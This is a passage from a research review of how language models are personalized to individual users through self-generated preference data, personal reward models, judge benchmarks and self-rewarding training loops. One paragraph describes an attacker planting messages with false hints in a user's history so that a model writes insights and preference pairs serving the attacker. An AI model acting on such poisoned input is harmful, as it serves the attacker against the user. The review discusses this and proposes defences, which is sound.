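Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) develop this idea in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, where they call it "sharpening". They observe that models are often better at recognizing a good response than at producing one. A model can easily compute the probability of a finished response, but finding the most probable of all possible responses can be intractable. If a model gives better responses higher scores, training it towards the responses it scores highest can make good answers more frequent.

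They tested the simplest such score, the probability of the whole response. For each prompt, they sampled 50 responses and kept the most probable. Across seven models and six tasks, this often gave more accurate answers than choosing the most likely word at each step. Training some of the models on responses selected this way also helped. In one case they examined, a small model solving maths problems, correct solutions tended to have higher probability than incorrect ones.

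Sharpening works only if the score tracks quality and the base model produces good responses often enough for sampling to find them. If the best response has a probability of 0.02, it takes 50 samples on average to see it once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples any such method needs grows in proportion to this number, averaged over prompts. Finding the right film tag is easy when only 15 are permitted, but an email in the user's style may be so improbable under the base model that no practical number of samples would include it.

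The score must track quality, which is harder to achieve for one user. When the score is the log of the response's probability, ideal preference training raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. In the earlier example, the model gave the majority's tag, "comedy", a probability of 0.40 and the film-tagger's tag, "dark comedy", 0.10. With β = 1, this sharpening raises the odds in favour of "comedy" from 4:1 to 16:1 and makes "dark comedy" rarer.

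Sharpening can help this user if the model has the user's history in its prompt and already favours the right answer. Suppose it gives "dark comedy", the right answer, a probability of 0.40 and "comedy" 0.30. With β = 0.1, sharpening raises the odds in favour of "dark comedy" from 1.3:1 to about 24:1. If the two probabilities were reversed, the same training would make "comedy" just as dominant.

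Sharpening thus leaves the limit on information in place, as Huang and colleagues stress. But further pairs need not repeat the error, because some errors come from chance in sampling rather than from a misreading. Suppose the model draws the right insight 70% of the time on average. If it has a 70% chance with every user, taking the majority of 15 sampled insights raises the figure to 95%. If it always succeeds with 70% of users and always fails with the rest, more samples change nothing. It might instead succeed 90% of the time with three quarters of users and 10% of the time with the remaining quarter, which also averages 70%. The majority of 15 insights would then be right for almost all of the first group and wrong for almost all of the second. Overall accuracy would rise only to about 75%, and the remaining errors would be harder to spot because the model would make them consistently.

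More recent experiments support the view that such training amplifies what a model already knows. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small base models on unfiltered text that the models had generated from an empty prompt. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved at reasoning, maths and code, though some of the gains faded with further training. LLaMA-3.2-1B improved only on comprehension-style tests and got worse at code. Generating more text from the same source brought little additional lasting benefit.

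The Qwen model was also trained on text from other models, but its own text worked best, followed by text from the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Text from Qwen3-8B, a more capable model with different training, helped less, and text from LLaMA often did harm. This is a reason to let the model being adapted write its own pairs, but the benefit comes from how well the text suits the model, not from any new information in it.

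A model has seen many programs and proofs during pretraining, so later training can bring out maths and coding skills that it rarely shows, but it has probably seen nothing written by most private individuals. In separate tests with another family of models, Alemohammad and colleagues found that training on self-generated text preserved or improved general abilities while cutting verbatim recall of held-out passages by over 95%. The passages were unrelated to personalization, but the result suggests that this kind of training can weaken specific memories while it strengthens general skills.

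### Filling gaps with knowledge of other people

A model can use patterns learned from other people to interpret a user's short history. Someone who prefers a quiet dinner to a rooftop party may also prefer photography to team sports, even if the history contains nothing about hobbies. In *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization), Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used over a million synthetic preferences to train a model to make such inferences. Each training example shows the model several choices by one invented user, then trains it to favour the response that this user would choose for another question. Because the user varies between examples, the model has to learn to infer tastes from choices rather than learn one fixed set of tastes.

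For general questions, the team created 1,500 invented users, starting from age, location and gender. Several models wrote the responses and GPT-4o labelled them, so these pairs are synthetic but mostly not self-generated. When a user's description didn't settle which response they would prefer, GPT-4o picked one at random and added a matching detail to the description. This avoided contradictions such as a user preferring vegan cake in one pair and a steakhouse in another. Repeated labels for the same pair were almost random before GPT-4o added these details and much more consistent afterwards.

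Singh and colleagues argue that the random choices keep their data from being limited to what the language model has learned. The choices do create combinations of traits that a model might not generate on its own, which probably helps it with unusual users. But the random details describe invented people, so they add no information about a real user.

The team adapted the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and had GPT-4o compare its responses with those of the original model, on behalf of invented users who were not in the training data:

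| Method | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|
| User's choices in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| Training on everyone's preferences together | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, with the model first writing an insight | 90.3% |
| True description of the user in the prompt | 90.9% |

FSPO won more comparisons when it was given more of the user's choices: 65.7% with one, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. Each choice between two responses provides at most one bit of information, so eight choices can distinguish at most 256 kinds of user.

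In the test on real users, 50 people recruited online each chose between pairs of responses to nine questions, and the model used those choices to answer 11 new questions. FSPO's responses won 68.2% of comparisons against the original model and 72.3% against a model given only supervised training on the synthetic data. The responses were kept similar in length, format and number of viewpoints, so these features should not explain the result.

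The test shows that training on invented users can produce responses that real people prefer. It is less clear how much of that preference came from personalization, because the original model was given none of the participants' choices and the test left out the model trained on everyone's preferences together. That model had won 72.4% of comparisons with invented users without any information about them, so general improvements could account for much of the 68.2%. PRISM, a dataset of real people's preferences, provides better evidence of personalization. On PRISM, FSPO predicted 82.8% of held-out choices, while a model trained on everyone's preferences together predicted 61.7%.

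FSPO adds other models' knowledge and new choices by the user, which relaxes the premise that everything comes from an existing history and the model being adapted. Anything it learned about a particular participant could come only from those nine choices. It inferred the rest from people in general, which works less well for more unusual users. In one published example, the invented user was a travel blogger who liked dark humour and suspense. From her choices, the model inferred that she valued human connection, nature and personal growth, and it suggested volunteering in a community garden. Singh and colleagues consider this a good match, but the description would fit many people.

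### Checking an insight against behaviour

A user's own behaviour can also show whether an insight is good. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (Ju, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this behaviour to train a model to write better insights. Its method, BUMP, holds back one of the 15 latest items in a user's history and gives the rest to the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, which writes an insight. A frozen copy of Qwen3-4B acts as judge. Given the insight, the judge ranks the hidden item and eight items from other users by how likely each is to belong to this user. It also ranks this user's insight and eight others by how well each fits the hidden item.

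If the correct candidate comes in at rank k, the reward for that ranking is

1 / log₂(k + 1)

First place scores 1, second place 0.63 and last place 0.30. The insight "enjoys films" would score low because it fits everyone, while "labels bleak satires as dark comedy" would score high if the hidden item is a bleak satire with that tag. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring insights more likely. Without a length penalty, the trained models tend to pad their insights with statements that fit almost anything.

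To test the insights, Ju and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the real answers to LaMP tasks, each time with different information about the user in the prompt. BUMP+ is a version that uses harder comparisons, such as insights about users with similar histories.

| Information about the user | Film tags, accuracy | Ratings, MAE | Headlines, ROUGE-1 | Tweets, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 0.252 | 0.160 | 0.511 |
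| 15 latest history items | 88.8% | 0.211 | 0.210 | 0.542 |
| Insight by untrained Qwen3-4B | 71.3% | 0.236 | 0.183 | 0.520 |
| Insight by Gemini 3 Pro | 88.0% | 0.222 | 0.195 | 0.526 |
| BUMP | 89.4% | 0.226 | 0.197 | 0.530 |
| BUMP+ | 89.9% | 0.214 | 0.199 | 0.536 |

On film tags, insights that Qwen3-4B wrote without BUMP's training kept less than half of the improvement that the history items gave. Chameleon also relies on insights from a model without such training, but its prompts include the selected history, which should limit the loss. BUMP's training recovered all of the improvement on film tags and much of it on the other tasks. Its insights also did about as well as those from a model trained directly on the correct answers. The comparison with Gemini is less fair, because Gemini's insights were limited to two or three sentences.

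The history items still gave the best result on eight of the study's eleven measures, which is expected if a summary can lose information about the user but not add any. Ju and colleagues write that BUMP+ also has a lower rating error than the history items, but their table shows 0.214 for BUMP+ and 0.211 for the history items. Where an insight did better, mainly on film tags, it probably presented the same evidence in a more usable form.

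BUMP therefore weakens the conclusion that a misreading must persist. During training, an insight that fits the user's hidden behaviour poorly gets a low reward, regardless of what the model that wrote it would have concluded. The limit on information remains, and BUMP still depends partly on the judge, which may favour certain styles of writing. Nothing checks the final insight about each user, which the frozen model writes once and every later prompt reuses.

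Insights also earn a high reward for identifying the user, even if they don't describe what the user prefers. If someone writes stiff emails only because an employer expects them, the insight "writes stiff, formal emails" would still earn a high reward, because it distinguishes their other emails from those of more relaxed writers. A model writing preference pairs from this insight would then mark the stiff draft as preferred every time.

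## How well models predict one person's preferences

Researchers can test how well a model predicts a person's preferences by giving it some information about the person and two responses, asking which response the person would choose, and comparing its answers with the person's actual choices. Random guessing would be right half the time. Self-generated preference data rely on this ability even when no judge compares the finished responses, because an insight about a person is also a prediction of what that person will like.

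### GPT-4 as a judge in 2024

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, ran an early test with GPT-4 and three other models. They used four datasets, each with two options per question:

| Dataset | Information about the person | Correct option | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | Attributes such as income and location | Text that reflects those attributes | 94.6% |
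| PRISM | Participant's profile | Chatbot response the participant preferred | 72.8% |
| OpinionQA | Demographics | Participant's answer to a survey question | 63.5% |
| Empathetic Conversations | Demographics and personality | Participant's response to a news article | 59.1% |

The average is 72.5%, but it falls to 65.1% without the Reddit dataset. In that dataset, one of the two texts being compared openly reflects the person's attributes and the other does not, so Dong and colleagues doubt that the dataset tests personalization at all.

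Even these figures overstate what GPT-4 inferred about individuals. In a further test, the team told it only each participant's religion. Accuracy fell from about 63% to 59% on OpinionQA but stayed at 72.7% on PRISM. The rest of the profile therefore made no measurable difference on PRISM, where GPT-4 was probably choosing the response that most people would find better.

On 300 of the OpinionQA questions, three crowdworkers each predicted the answer of a participant they didn't know, using the same information as GPT-4. Their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. The similar scores suggest that the profiles often contained too little information to predict the answer, though a better judge might do better than both.

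### Judges and reward models in 2026

The closest recent equivalent is a test of P-GenRM, a personal reward model, which scores responses by how well they suit one user. It uses some of the user's earlier choices to describe what the user seems to want from the current request, turns that description into weighted criteria and scores both responses against them. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested it on real users' choices from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Other researchers had filtered both datasets to keep difficult comparisons on which personal taste matters. Chance accuracy is again 50%.

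| Judge | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no information about the user | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with the user's earlier choices | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| o3 | 64.5% | 56.3% |
| o3, told to write a persona and criteria first | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| Reward model trained on everyone's choices | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM (8B) | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM (8B), average of 24 scorings | 75.9% | 68.1% |

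The Llama rows are the most relevant to self-generated data, because they show what a small instruction-tuned model can do without special training. Seeing the user's earlier choices raised its accuracy by only two to four points. Having o3 spell out criteria before judging helped more, so part of the difficulty is in using the evidence once it is available.

P-GenRM's results look less impressive when compared with those of the reward model trained on everyone's choices, without information about the individual. Personal information and the rest of P-GenRM's design together added 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.0 on PRISM, with standard errors of about 2 and 0.6 points. The version with 24 scorings combines 16 based on the user with 8 based on similar users. Scorings based on similar users alone reached just 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, so similar users' preferences were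 a poor substitute for the user's own.

FSPO, which Singh and colleagues trained on invented users, scored higher on PRISM, predicting 82.8% of held-out choices. The filtering in P-GenRM's test probably explains some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since models trained on everyone's preferences scored about the same in both tests (61.7% and 63.3%). Results on one dataset can evidently depend heavily on how researchers select the comparisons and what they show the model.

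*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions, each asked by a different person and paired with a list of points that person wanted an answer to address. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two responses to each question, one that addressed these points and one that deliberately avoided them, and a judge had to pick the one that addressed them. The best judge, also Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 72.4% and 75.9% across three subject areas, compared with 67.3% to 73.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 65.5% to 70.9% for GPT-5.1.

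These judges saw nothing about the user, so their scores measure how often the response that suits the user is also the one a stranger would pick, not how well the judges infer a person's preferences. Ma and colleagues attribute the high scores to this overlap. In one example, a user wanted advice on communicating with their supervisor, and such advice would suit nearly anyone in that situation.

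The responses also differed in general quality. Human evaluators rated both the chosen and rejected responses highly, but scored the rejected ones 0.4 to 0.7 points lower out of 5 for helpfulness. Simple classifiers that used only features such as sentence length or the frequency of words like "the" and "of" picked the right response 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues consider this accuracy too low for style to be a reliable shortcut, but several of the reward models they tested did no better.

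Adding the user's past questions to the prompt made general-purpose reward models less accurate. Among models the team trained, the history helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 12 of 15 comparisons but helped a 3-billion-parameter one in only 5. When Gemini 3 Flash received the user's actual list of wishes, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. A current model can easily compare two responses against known wishes, and most errors come from not knowing them.

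In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) started from real conversations between people and chatbots. For each request, models wrote a generic response and one personalized with attributes of the user that human annotators had judged relevant. Three annotators then rated on a five-point scale which response they preferred in light of each attribute. In 54.6% of cases, they rated the personalized response no better than the generic one.

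The models' own ratings matched the annotators' only loosely. Rank correlation is 1 if two judges put the responses in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. It was 0.31 for GPT-5.4, 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.38 for Llama 3.3 70B, and below 0.2 for two other models. Small reward models trained on the human ratings reached about 0.3.

A correlation of 0.3 is reasonable given that the annotators' correlation with each other was only 0.325. By a standard approximation, a fourth person who agreed with them to the same extent would have a correlation of about 0.44 with their average. The best models therefore came fairly close to an additional annotator in how they ordered the responses. However, their ratings were much too high. The annotators' ratings averaged 3.2, barely above the neutral 3, while Llama's averaged 4.0. This inflation doesn't affect rank correlation, but a system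 that used such ratings to decide whether to personalize would do so far too often.

### Why the figures differ

*PersonaFeedback* also measures how often models agree with evaluators who chose between responses for invented users. With the user's description in the prompt, GPT-4.1 picked the evaluators' choice 90.6% of the time in the easy tier of user-specific questions, 76.5% in the medium tier and 69.1% in the hard tier. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest in the hard tier, at 71.3%. Models trained for long reasoning did no better overall than ordinary chat models.

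| Study | Whose preferences | Standard of truth | Chance level | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Real participants | Mostly their own choices and answers | 50% | 72.5% on average |
| Zhang, Lin and colleagues | Real users | Their own choices, filtered for difficulty | 50% | 75.9% and 68.1% |
| Ma and colleagues | Real people asking questions | Whether the response follows the asker's list | 50% | 75.9%, without a user profile |
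| Tao and colleagues | Invented users | Majority of nine outside evaluators | 50% | 71.3% in the hard tier |
| Zhang, Liu and August | Real users | Average rating by three outside annotators | Correlation of 0 | Correlation of 0.38 |

Accuracy depends as much on the choice of comparisons as on the choice of judge. GPT-4 scored 72.8% on PRISM in 2024, while o3, a much stronger model, scored 56.3% on the filtered version. o3's score is lower because the filter removed many easy comparisons, in which one response was better for almost everyone.

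The accuracy figures can depend just as much on whose answers count as correct. An outside evaluator also has to guess what the user would prefer. Suppose evaluators are right 63% of the time, like the crowdworkers in Dong and colleagues' test. A perfect judge would agree with them only 63% of the time and look mediocre. A judge that was also right 63% of the time, but made mistakes independently of the evaluators, would agree with them about 53% of the time. If the judge and the evaluators rely on the same stereotypes, they can agree far more often, including on wrong answers.

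*PersonaFeedback* limits this problem by discarding comparisons when too few of its nine evaluators agreed. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also removes the cases where tastes differ most. The users are invented, so nobody can ask them whether the majority was right.

With ROUGE as the oracle reward, the test measures how well a judge predicts word overlap, and a judge that fails at this may still correctly predict which response the user would rather read.

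### How far individuals depart from the average

If everyone had much the same preferences, a model could do well without knowing anything about the user. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) studied 115 Chatbot Arena users who had each voted in at least 25 comparisons. They ranked up to 20 language models by each user's votes and measured how well each ranking matched the overall ranking.

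How closely individual users' rankings matched the overall ranking depended on how Gârbacea and colleagues turned votes into rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, a method from chess that adjusts both competitors' scores after every contest, but only 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model. For 57% of users, the Bradley-Terry correlation was below 0.1. The researchers conclude that overall rankings are a poor guide to what most individuals prefer, and suggest that the Bradley-Terry model captures individual differences that Elo smooths out.

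Noise is another explanation. The average user asked 59 different questions, or about six comparisons per model if the user encountered all 20. If everyone had identical tastes and a model won 60% of its comparisons overall, it would still win three or fewer out of six for about 46% of users. Bradley-Terry scores are especially unstable with so few votes, because a model that wins all of its comparisons has no finite best estimate of its strength. Elo limits how far each vote can move a score. Real differences in taste and small samples both lower the correlations, and the study doesn't separate them. Splitting each user's votes in half and ranking the models on each half would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

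Gârbacea and colleagues used the topics and style of users' questions to predict individual Elo ratings, with 35% less error than when they gave everyone the average. However, they tested the predictions on only 18 users, and they had chosen the design of their prediction model based on its performance on those same users.

*PersonaFeedback* can't show how much people differ, because it contains no real individuals. It does show that preferences are hard to predict when the differences between answers are fine. Preference pairs that contrast a personal answer with a neutral one, such as Chameleon's, mostly test easier distinctions.

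### A profile that does not settle the question

Some predictions are wrong because the facts in a person's profile have no bearing on the question, a problem Dong and colleagues call persona sparsity. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, doesn't help much in predicting what they like to drink. Persona sparsity probably explains why GPT-4 did so poorly on Empathetic Conversations, where most participants responded to distressing news in similar ways and their demographics gave little indication of how they differed.

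More direct information about a person improves predictions only slightly. In a preliminary test by Zhang, Lin and colleagues on a sample of PRISM, o3 predicted 62.4% of participants' choices with no information about them, 63.3% with their demographics and 64.2% with their own instructions for how an AI should behave. It reached 66.2% with those instructions, an inferred persona and the participants' ratings of how much qualities such as factuality mattered to them. Even when people had stated what they wanted, o3 mispredicted about a third of their choices. Some choices probably depend more on the content of the two responses than on any lasting preference, and some may be close to random.

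A model can also miss useful information in a user's history. Tao and colleagues found that models given pieces of a user's past data retrieved as relevant, instead of a full description, did about as well as models given no user data. In one case, a user from Northeast China asked what to eat after skiing, and the system retrieved notes about a weight-loss diet but nothing about where the user came from.

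### Preferences that change with the request

The same person may want a short answer while driving and a long one at home, so an accurate insight about their preferences can be wrong for a particular request. A model has to infer which preference applies, and the evidence may be in a part of the user's history that seems unrelated.

*VIBE-Bench* tests a harder form of this problem. In its main task, a user has talked to a chatbot about work and leisure, and later describes something distressing. The model has to infer one of the user's personality traits from the earlier conversations, choose a way of coping with emotions that suits this trait, and write a supportive reply. Nothing in the history mentions coping with emotions, so searching it for similar passages helps little.

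Without any history, six models chose the intended strategy 21.5% of the time on average. Giving them the full history lowered this to 18.4%, and giving them a summary of the user raised it to 24.2%. Fine-tuning on examples would look successful if judged by text overlap, because it made the replies much more similar to the reference texts, but the models chose the intended strategy only 18.0% of the time.

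In a further test, the conversations explicitly stated the user's preferred strategy, and the fine-tuned models got every case right. When the conversations instead stated the personality trait and the models had only to choose a matching strategy, two models scored 57% and 68%. The main difficulty was therefore inferring the preferred strategy from the trait.

A model can fail this test without misjudging a real person, because the users are synthetic and the strategies counted as correct come from psychological research on how traits and coping strategies go together in large groups. Even a model that learned these links perfectly would be wrong about anyone who doesn't fit them. The benchmark's documentation describes the links as tendencies, not truths about individuals, and advises against letting them override what a user says.

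### Irrelevant preferences applied anyway

Models also apply preferences when they shouldn't. Someone who likes music with a strong beat may ask for something to help them sleep, and an assistant that remembers the preference may suggest dance tracks. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models avoid this. Each case combines a request with one stored preference, and the model must decide whether to ignore the preference, give it some weight or let it determine the answer. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Models generated the 953 cases and people checked the labels.

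| Correct treatment | Humans | Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the preference | 86% | 6% | 38% | 28% | 12% |
| Give it some weight | 100% | 84% | 78% | 34% | 58% |
| Let it determine the answer | 98% | 24% | 82% | 96% | 82% |

Three of the four models scored below chance when they should have ignored the preference, by margins ranging from slight to large, even though the prompt told them to consider whether it applied. Scores this low indicate a strong tendency to use whatever the prompt contains. When there were several preferences to sort at once, humans sorted all of them correctly in 73% of cases, compared with 2% to 6% for the models.

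Feng and colleagues report that more capable models were worse at ignoring preferences. In their tests with a single preference, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, but the smallest model did worst of all, so the trend isn't steady. All four models have newer successors, so the exact scores are out of date.

Newer models show the same tendency. Zhang, Liu and August asked people and models whether each of 3,969 user attributes should affect the answer to a particular request. People labeled the attribute relevant about 20% of the time, and models did so 40% to 60% of the time. GPT-5.4 found 82% of the attributes that the human majority considered relevant, but two thirds of all the attributes it selected were irrelevant by the same standard. Qwen3-4B, a small model, labeled "creative" as relevant to a factual question about music theory.

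Reinforcement learning on the human judgments reduced the problem. After training, 61% of the attributes that Qwen3-4B selected were relevant, up from 27%, though it also missed more of the relevant ones. Its overall accuracy rose from 53% to 87%, but answering no every time would have scored about 82%.

Feng and colleagues tried a method that needs no training. For each way a preference could be used, the model generates the request the user would have written if they had intended that use, and compares it with the actual request. For example, a user who wanted an energetic song is unlikely to have asked for help sleeping. The model also estimates how plausible each intention is, given the stored preferences, and combines the two rankings. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, the share of preferences treated correctly rose from 55% to 83%. Simply instructing the model to check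 whether each preference applied lowered the share to 24%.

This tendency is especially harmful with self-generated pairs. Chameleon always marks the answer based on the insight as preferred, so when the insight doesn't apply, training strengthens the tendency.

### Misleading and harmful histories

A model can also draw wrong conclusions about a user from their history. Zhang, Liu and August had a model extract users' lasting attributes from real conversations and from synthetic ones written for other benchmarks. The share of attributes that annotators judged doubtful or wrong was about 22 percentage points higher for the real conversations, so tests with synthetic users probably overstate how well models perform.

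Overgeneralization caused 54% of the doubtful or rejected attributes, as when the model concluded from one translation request that a user was learning French. In another 20%, the conversation didn't contain the necessary evidence. In 16%, the model confused the content of a task with facts about the user. In one case, it concluded that someone had five years of marketing experience because a fictional cover letter mentioned it. GPT-5.4 sorted the errors into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

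Many of these mistakes are easy to fix once someone notices them. A small classifier trained on the annotators' labels caught 93% of the problem attributes, although about 40% of those it flagged were fine. When the original model revised the flagged attributes, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to over 90% in a trial with 250 attributes.

Biased histories are harder to detect, because every inference from them may be well supported. If someone uses an assistant only to write complaints, their history consists of angry letters, and the model may reasonably infer that they like an angry tone. Checking this inference against the history would seem to confirm it, so detecting the mistake requires knowing what the history leaves out.

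Not everything in a user's history comes from the user. People share accounts, paste in other people's emails and ask for help with documents they disagree with. The real-user data in this study groups conversations by IP address, which several people may share. An attacker could exploit this by sending the user messages that contain false hints about the user's preferences. If the model treats these messages as part of the user's history, it could write an insight and a whole set of preference pairs that serve the attacker. Recording who wrote each item and drawing insights only from the user's own words and choices would prevent the simplest attacks.

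The model may correctly infer a preference that it should not serve. A history full of abuse may accurately show that the user enjoys abusive jokes, and the Chameleon paper warns that such material could lead to toxic responses. Better prediction makes this worse, because training on the resulting pairs would make the model produce abuse more reliably. A separate safety check is needed to limit which preferences the model learns, however confident the model is about them.

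### Abstaining when unsure

When the evidence is weak, the model could decline to predict. Dong and colleagues had each model rate its certainty from 1 to 100 and treated ratings of about 80 or more as confident. GPT-4's results were:

| Dataset | Share of confident answers | Accuracy when confident | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 12% | About 90% | 70% |
| OpinionQA | 16% | 80% | 60% |
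| Empathetic Conversations | 1% | 4 out of 4 | 59% |

On the questions that people also answered, GPT-4 was right in 79% of its 48 confident predictions, and the human majority was right in 71% of its 42, though these samples are small. Weaker models' confidence ratings were less useful. GPT-3.5 rated almost all its OpinionQA answers as confident and was no more accurate on them than on the others. Command R+ was confident about only 2 of 3,015 answers. A confidence threshold that works for one model can therefore be useless for another.

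How confident a model should be before it personalizes depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the personal answer suits the user, b the benefit over a general answer if it does, and c the loss if it doesn't. Personalizing is worthwhile on average when

p > c / (b + c)

If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, a prediction is worth acting on when it is at least 50% likely to be right. If a mistake does four times as much harm, as it might when an assistant sends a message in the user's name, the threshold is 80%. GPT-4's confident answers on OpinionQA would only just meet that threshold, and its other answers would fall far short.

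For preference pairs, abstaining means leaving a pair out. Keeping only the confident OpinionQA answers would raise the share of correct labels from 63% to 80%, but it would remove more right labels (1,526) than wrong ones (1,009). With a short history, this may leave almost no pairs. Chameleon doesn't filter its pairs by confidence.

The confidence filter may also keep pairs that reveal little about the user. On PRISM, GPT-4 was confident in 120 comparisons when it had the participant's full profile and in 92 when it knew only their religion, and it was right on 88% of those 92. Most of its confidence must therefore have come from one response being better in general. Training on such pairs would teach the model what most people like and leave out the cases where this user differs.

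On OpinionQA, confidence depended much more on the profile. The number of confident answers fell from 480 to 10 when GPT-4 knew only the participant's religion. OpinionQA profiles consist of demographics, so GPT-4 was probably most confident about people whose group tends to share an opinion. Anyone who disagrees with such a group would get a confident but wrong prediction. To see whether a confidence score works for one person, a developer would have to check it against choices from that person's history that the model has not seen.

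When a prediction is uncertain, the model can also ask the user. Even one answer from the user adds information that self-generated pairs cannot supply, and the model could ask only about its least certain predictions. If it doesn't ask, it can give a general response, which annotators in Zhang, Liu and August's study rated at least as good as the personalized one in more than half of cases.

### When a model plays the user

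Many personalization studies lack real users, so a language model plays the user and chooses between responses. This can make the evaluation circular. Suppose a model wrongly concludes that the film-tagger loves dark comedies. It recommends one, and a judge given the same mistaken description of the user approves. The score rises, although the user only tags films as dark comedies and would have preferred something cheerful. A judge given the user's raw history instead may still make the same mistake, particularly if it is the same model.

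Zhang, Liu and August found evidence that models' writing habits affect how they judge responses. Some models often mention what they know about the user, with phrases like "given your interest in machine learning". Across the five models tested, those that did this more often when writing also rewarded it more when judging, with a rank correlation of 0.90, though five models is a very small sample. Human annotators gave almost the same ratings whether or not a response mentioned the user's attributes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely mentioned them when writing, rated responses 0.39 points lower when they did.

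Using a panel of different models might not solve this. In the same study's relevance test, models agreed with each other more than with people. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.60 between models, 0.43 between people and 0.30 between a model and a person. Several models can therefore agree on a wrong verdict, which makes it look reliable.

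A benchmark can also be circular if the same model writes and judges the responses. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses, scored highest as a judge without the user's profile, and got the near-perfect score when given the asker's list. It may have scored well because it was judging its own way of following a list. Ma and colleagues had people check the responses, and these people agreed that the chosen ones followed the lists much better. This supports the labels, but it doesn't rule out that Gemini had an advantage over the other judges.

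P-GenRM's main evaluation compares its predictions with real people's choices. To test users with little history, however, Zhang, Lin and colleagues had three advanced models rank responses from six others and treated that ranking as correct. P-GenRM's average rank correlation with it was 0.64, compared with 0.52 for an unadapted Llama 3.1 8B. This is weaker evidence than a match with users' own choices, because the ranking reflects other models' predictions of what a user would want.

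The most reliable way to avoid circular evaluation is to hold back some of the user's real choices and test the model against them. Where that is impossible, evaluators should use a judge from a different model family and give it evidence about the user that the writing model did not have. They should also ask a sample of real users to rate responses written for them, and compare the judge's verdicts with those ratings before relying on its other verdicts.

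## Self-rewarding loops and what they converge to

A judge that shares the writer's mistakes distorts an evaluation, and in a self-rewarding loop it also distorts the model. In each round, the model answers a set of prompts, judges its own answers and trains on those judgments, and the updated model then repeats the process. Such a loop could in principle keep adapting a model to a user long after the user had stopped supplying examples, but what it converges to depends on what the judge rewards.

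### One round of the original method

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started from Llama 2 70B, a model that was only pretrained, and first used human data to teach it two skills. It learned to answer from 3,200 human-written examples in Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. It learned to judge from 1,630 evaluations, each a short justification followed by a score. An earlier version of the model had written these evaluations, and the team kept only those that ranked the responses as human annotators had. Each round then has five steps:

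1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four responses to each prompt.
3. It scores each response from 0 to 5, three times over, and the average counts.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. DPO trains the model on the pairs.

The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

The scoring prompt awards one point for each of five qualities. A response earns the fourth point only if it is "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", as well as organized and helpful. This criterion suits a general assistant but would penalize an email that sounds like a particular user. The prompt's wording also strongly affects how well the scores match human judgment. Before the model was trained on any evaluations, its scores agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs under this prompt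 but only 26.6% under another five-point prompt, perhaps because many responses received the same score under the latter.

| Stage | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the human data | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

In early 2024, a win rate of 20.4% put the model ahead of Claude 2 and Gemini Pro. But GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and the responses more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the gain. In a small blind test, the researchers themselves also preferred responses from the later rounds. Accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds.

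Most of the improvement in judging came from human rankings. Training on evaluations filtered by those rankings raised agreement by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-training added 3.0. The loop also trained for general quality, for which thousands of rankings already existed. A loop for one user would have to start without a comparable set of that user's rankings.

### Agreement between rounds

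Smaller models have more trouble with such loops. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with about 7 billion parameters. Their starting scores suggest that both were instruction-tuned. Asking the models to score responses worked badly, so *CREAM* ranked responses by the implicit reward, with the starting model as the reference.

A label made this way always matches the order the model already favours. If two responses are equally good, an accidental difference determines which one is labelled preferred, and DPO then turns that difference into a firm preference. CREAM tries to detect this by checking whether the previous round's model ranks the responses the same way.

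For each prompt, the current model writes five responses, and both versions rank them. Five responses form ten pairs. Suppose the two versions order eight pairs alike and two differently. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, is then (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. CREAM averages τ over all prompts and converts it into a consistency rate, C = (τ + 1) / 2, which is 0.8 in this case. It then trains on the best and worst responses in both orders:

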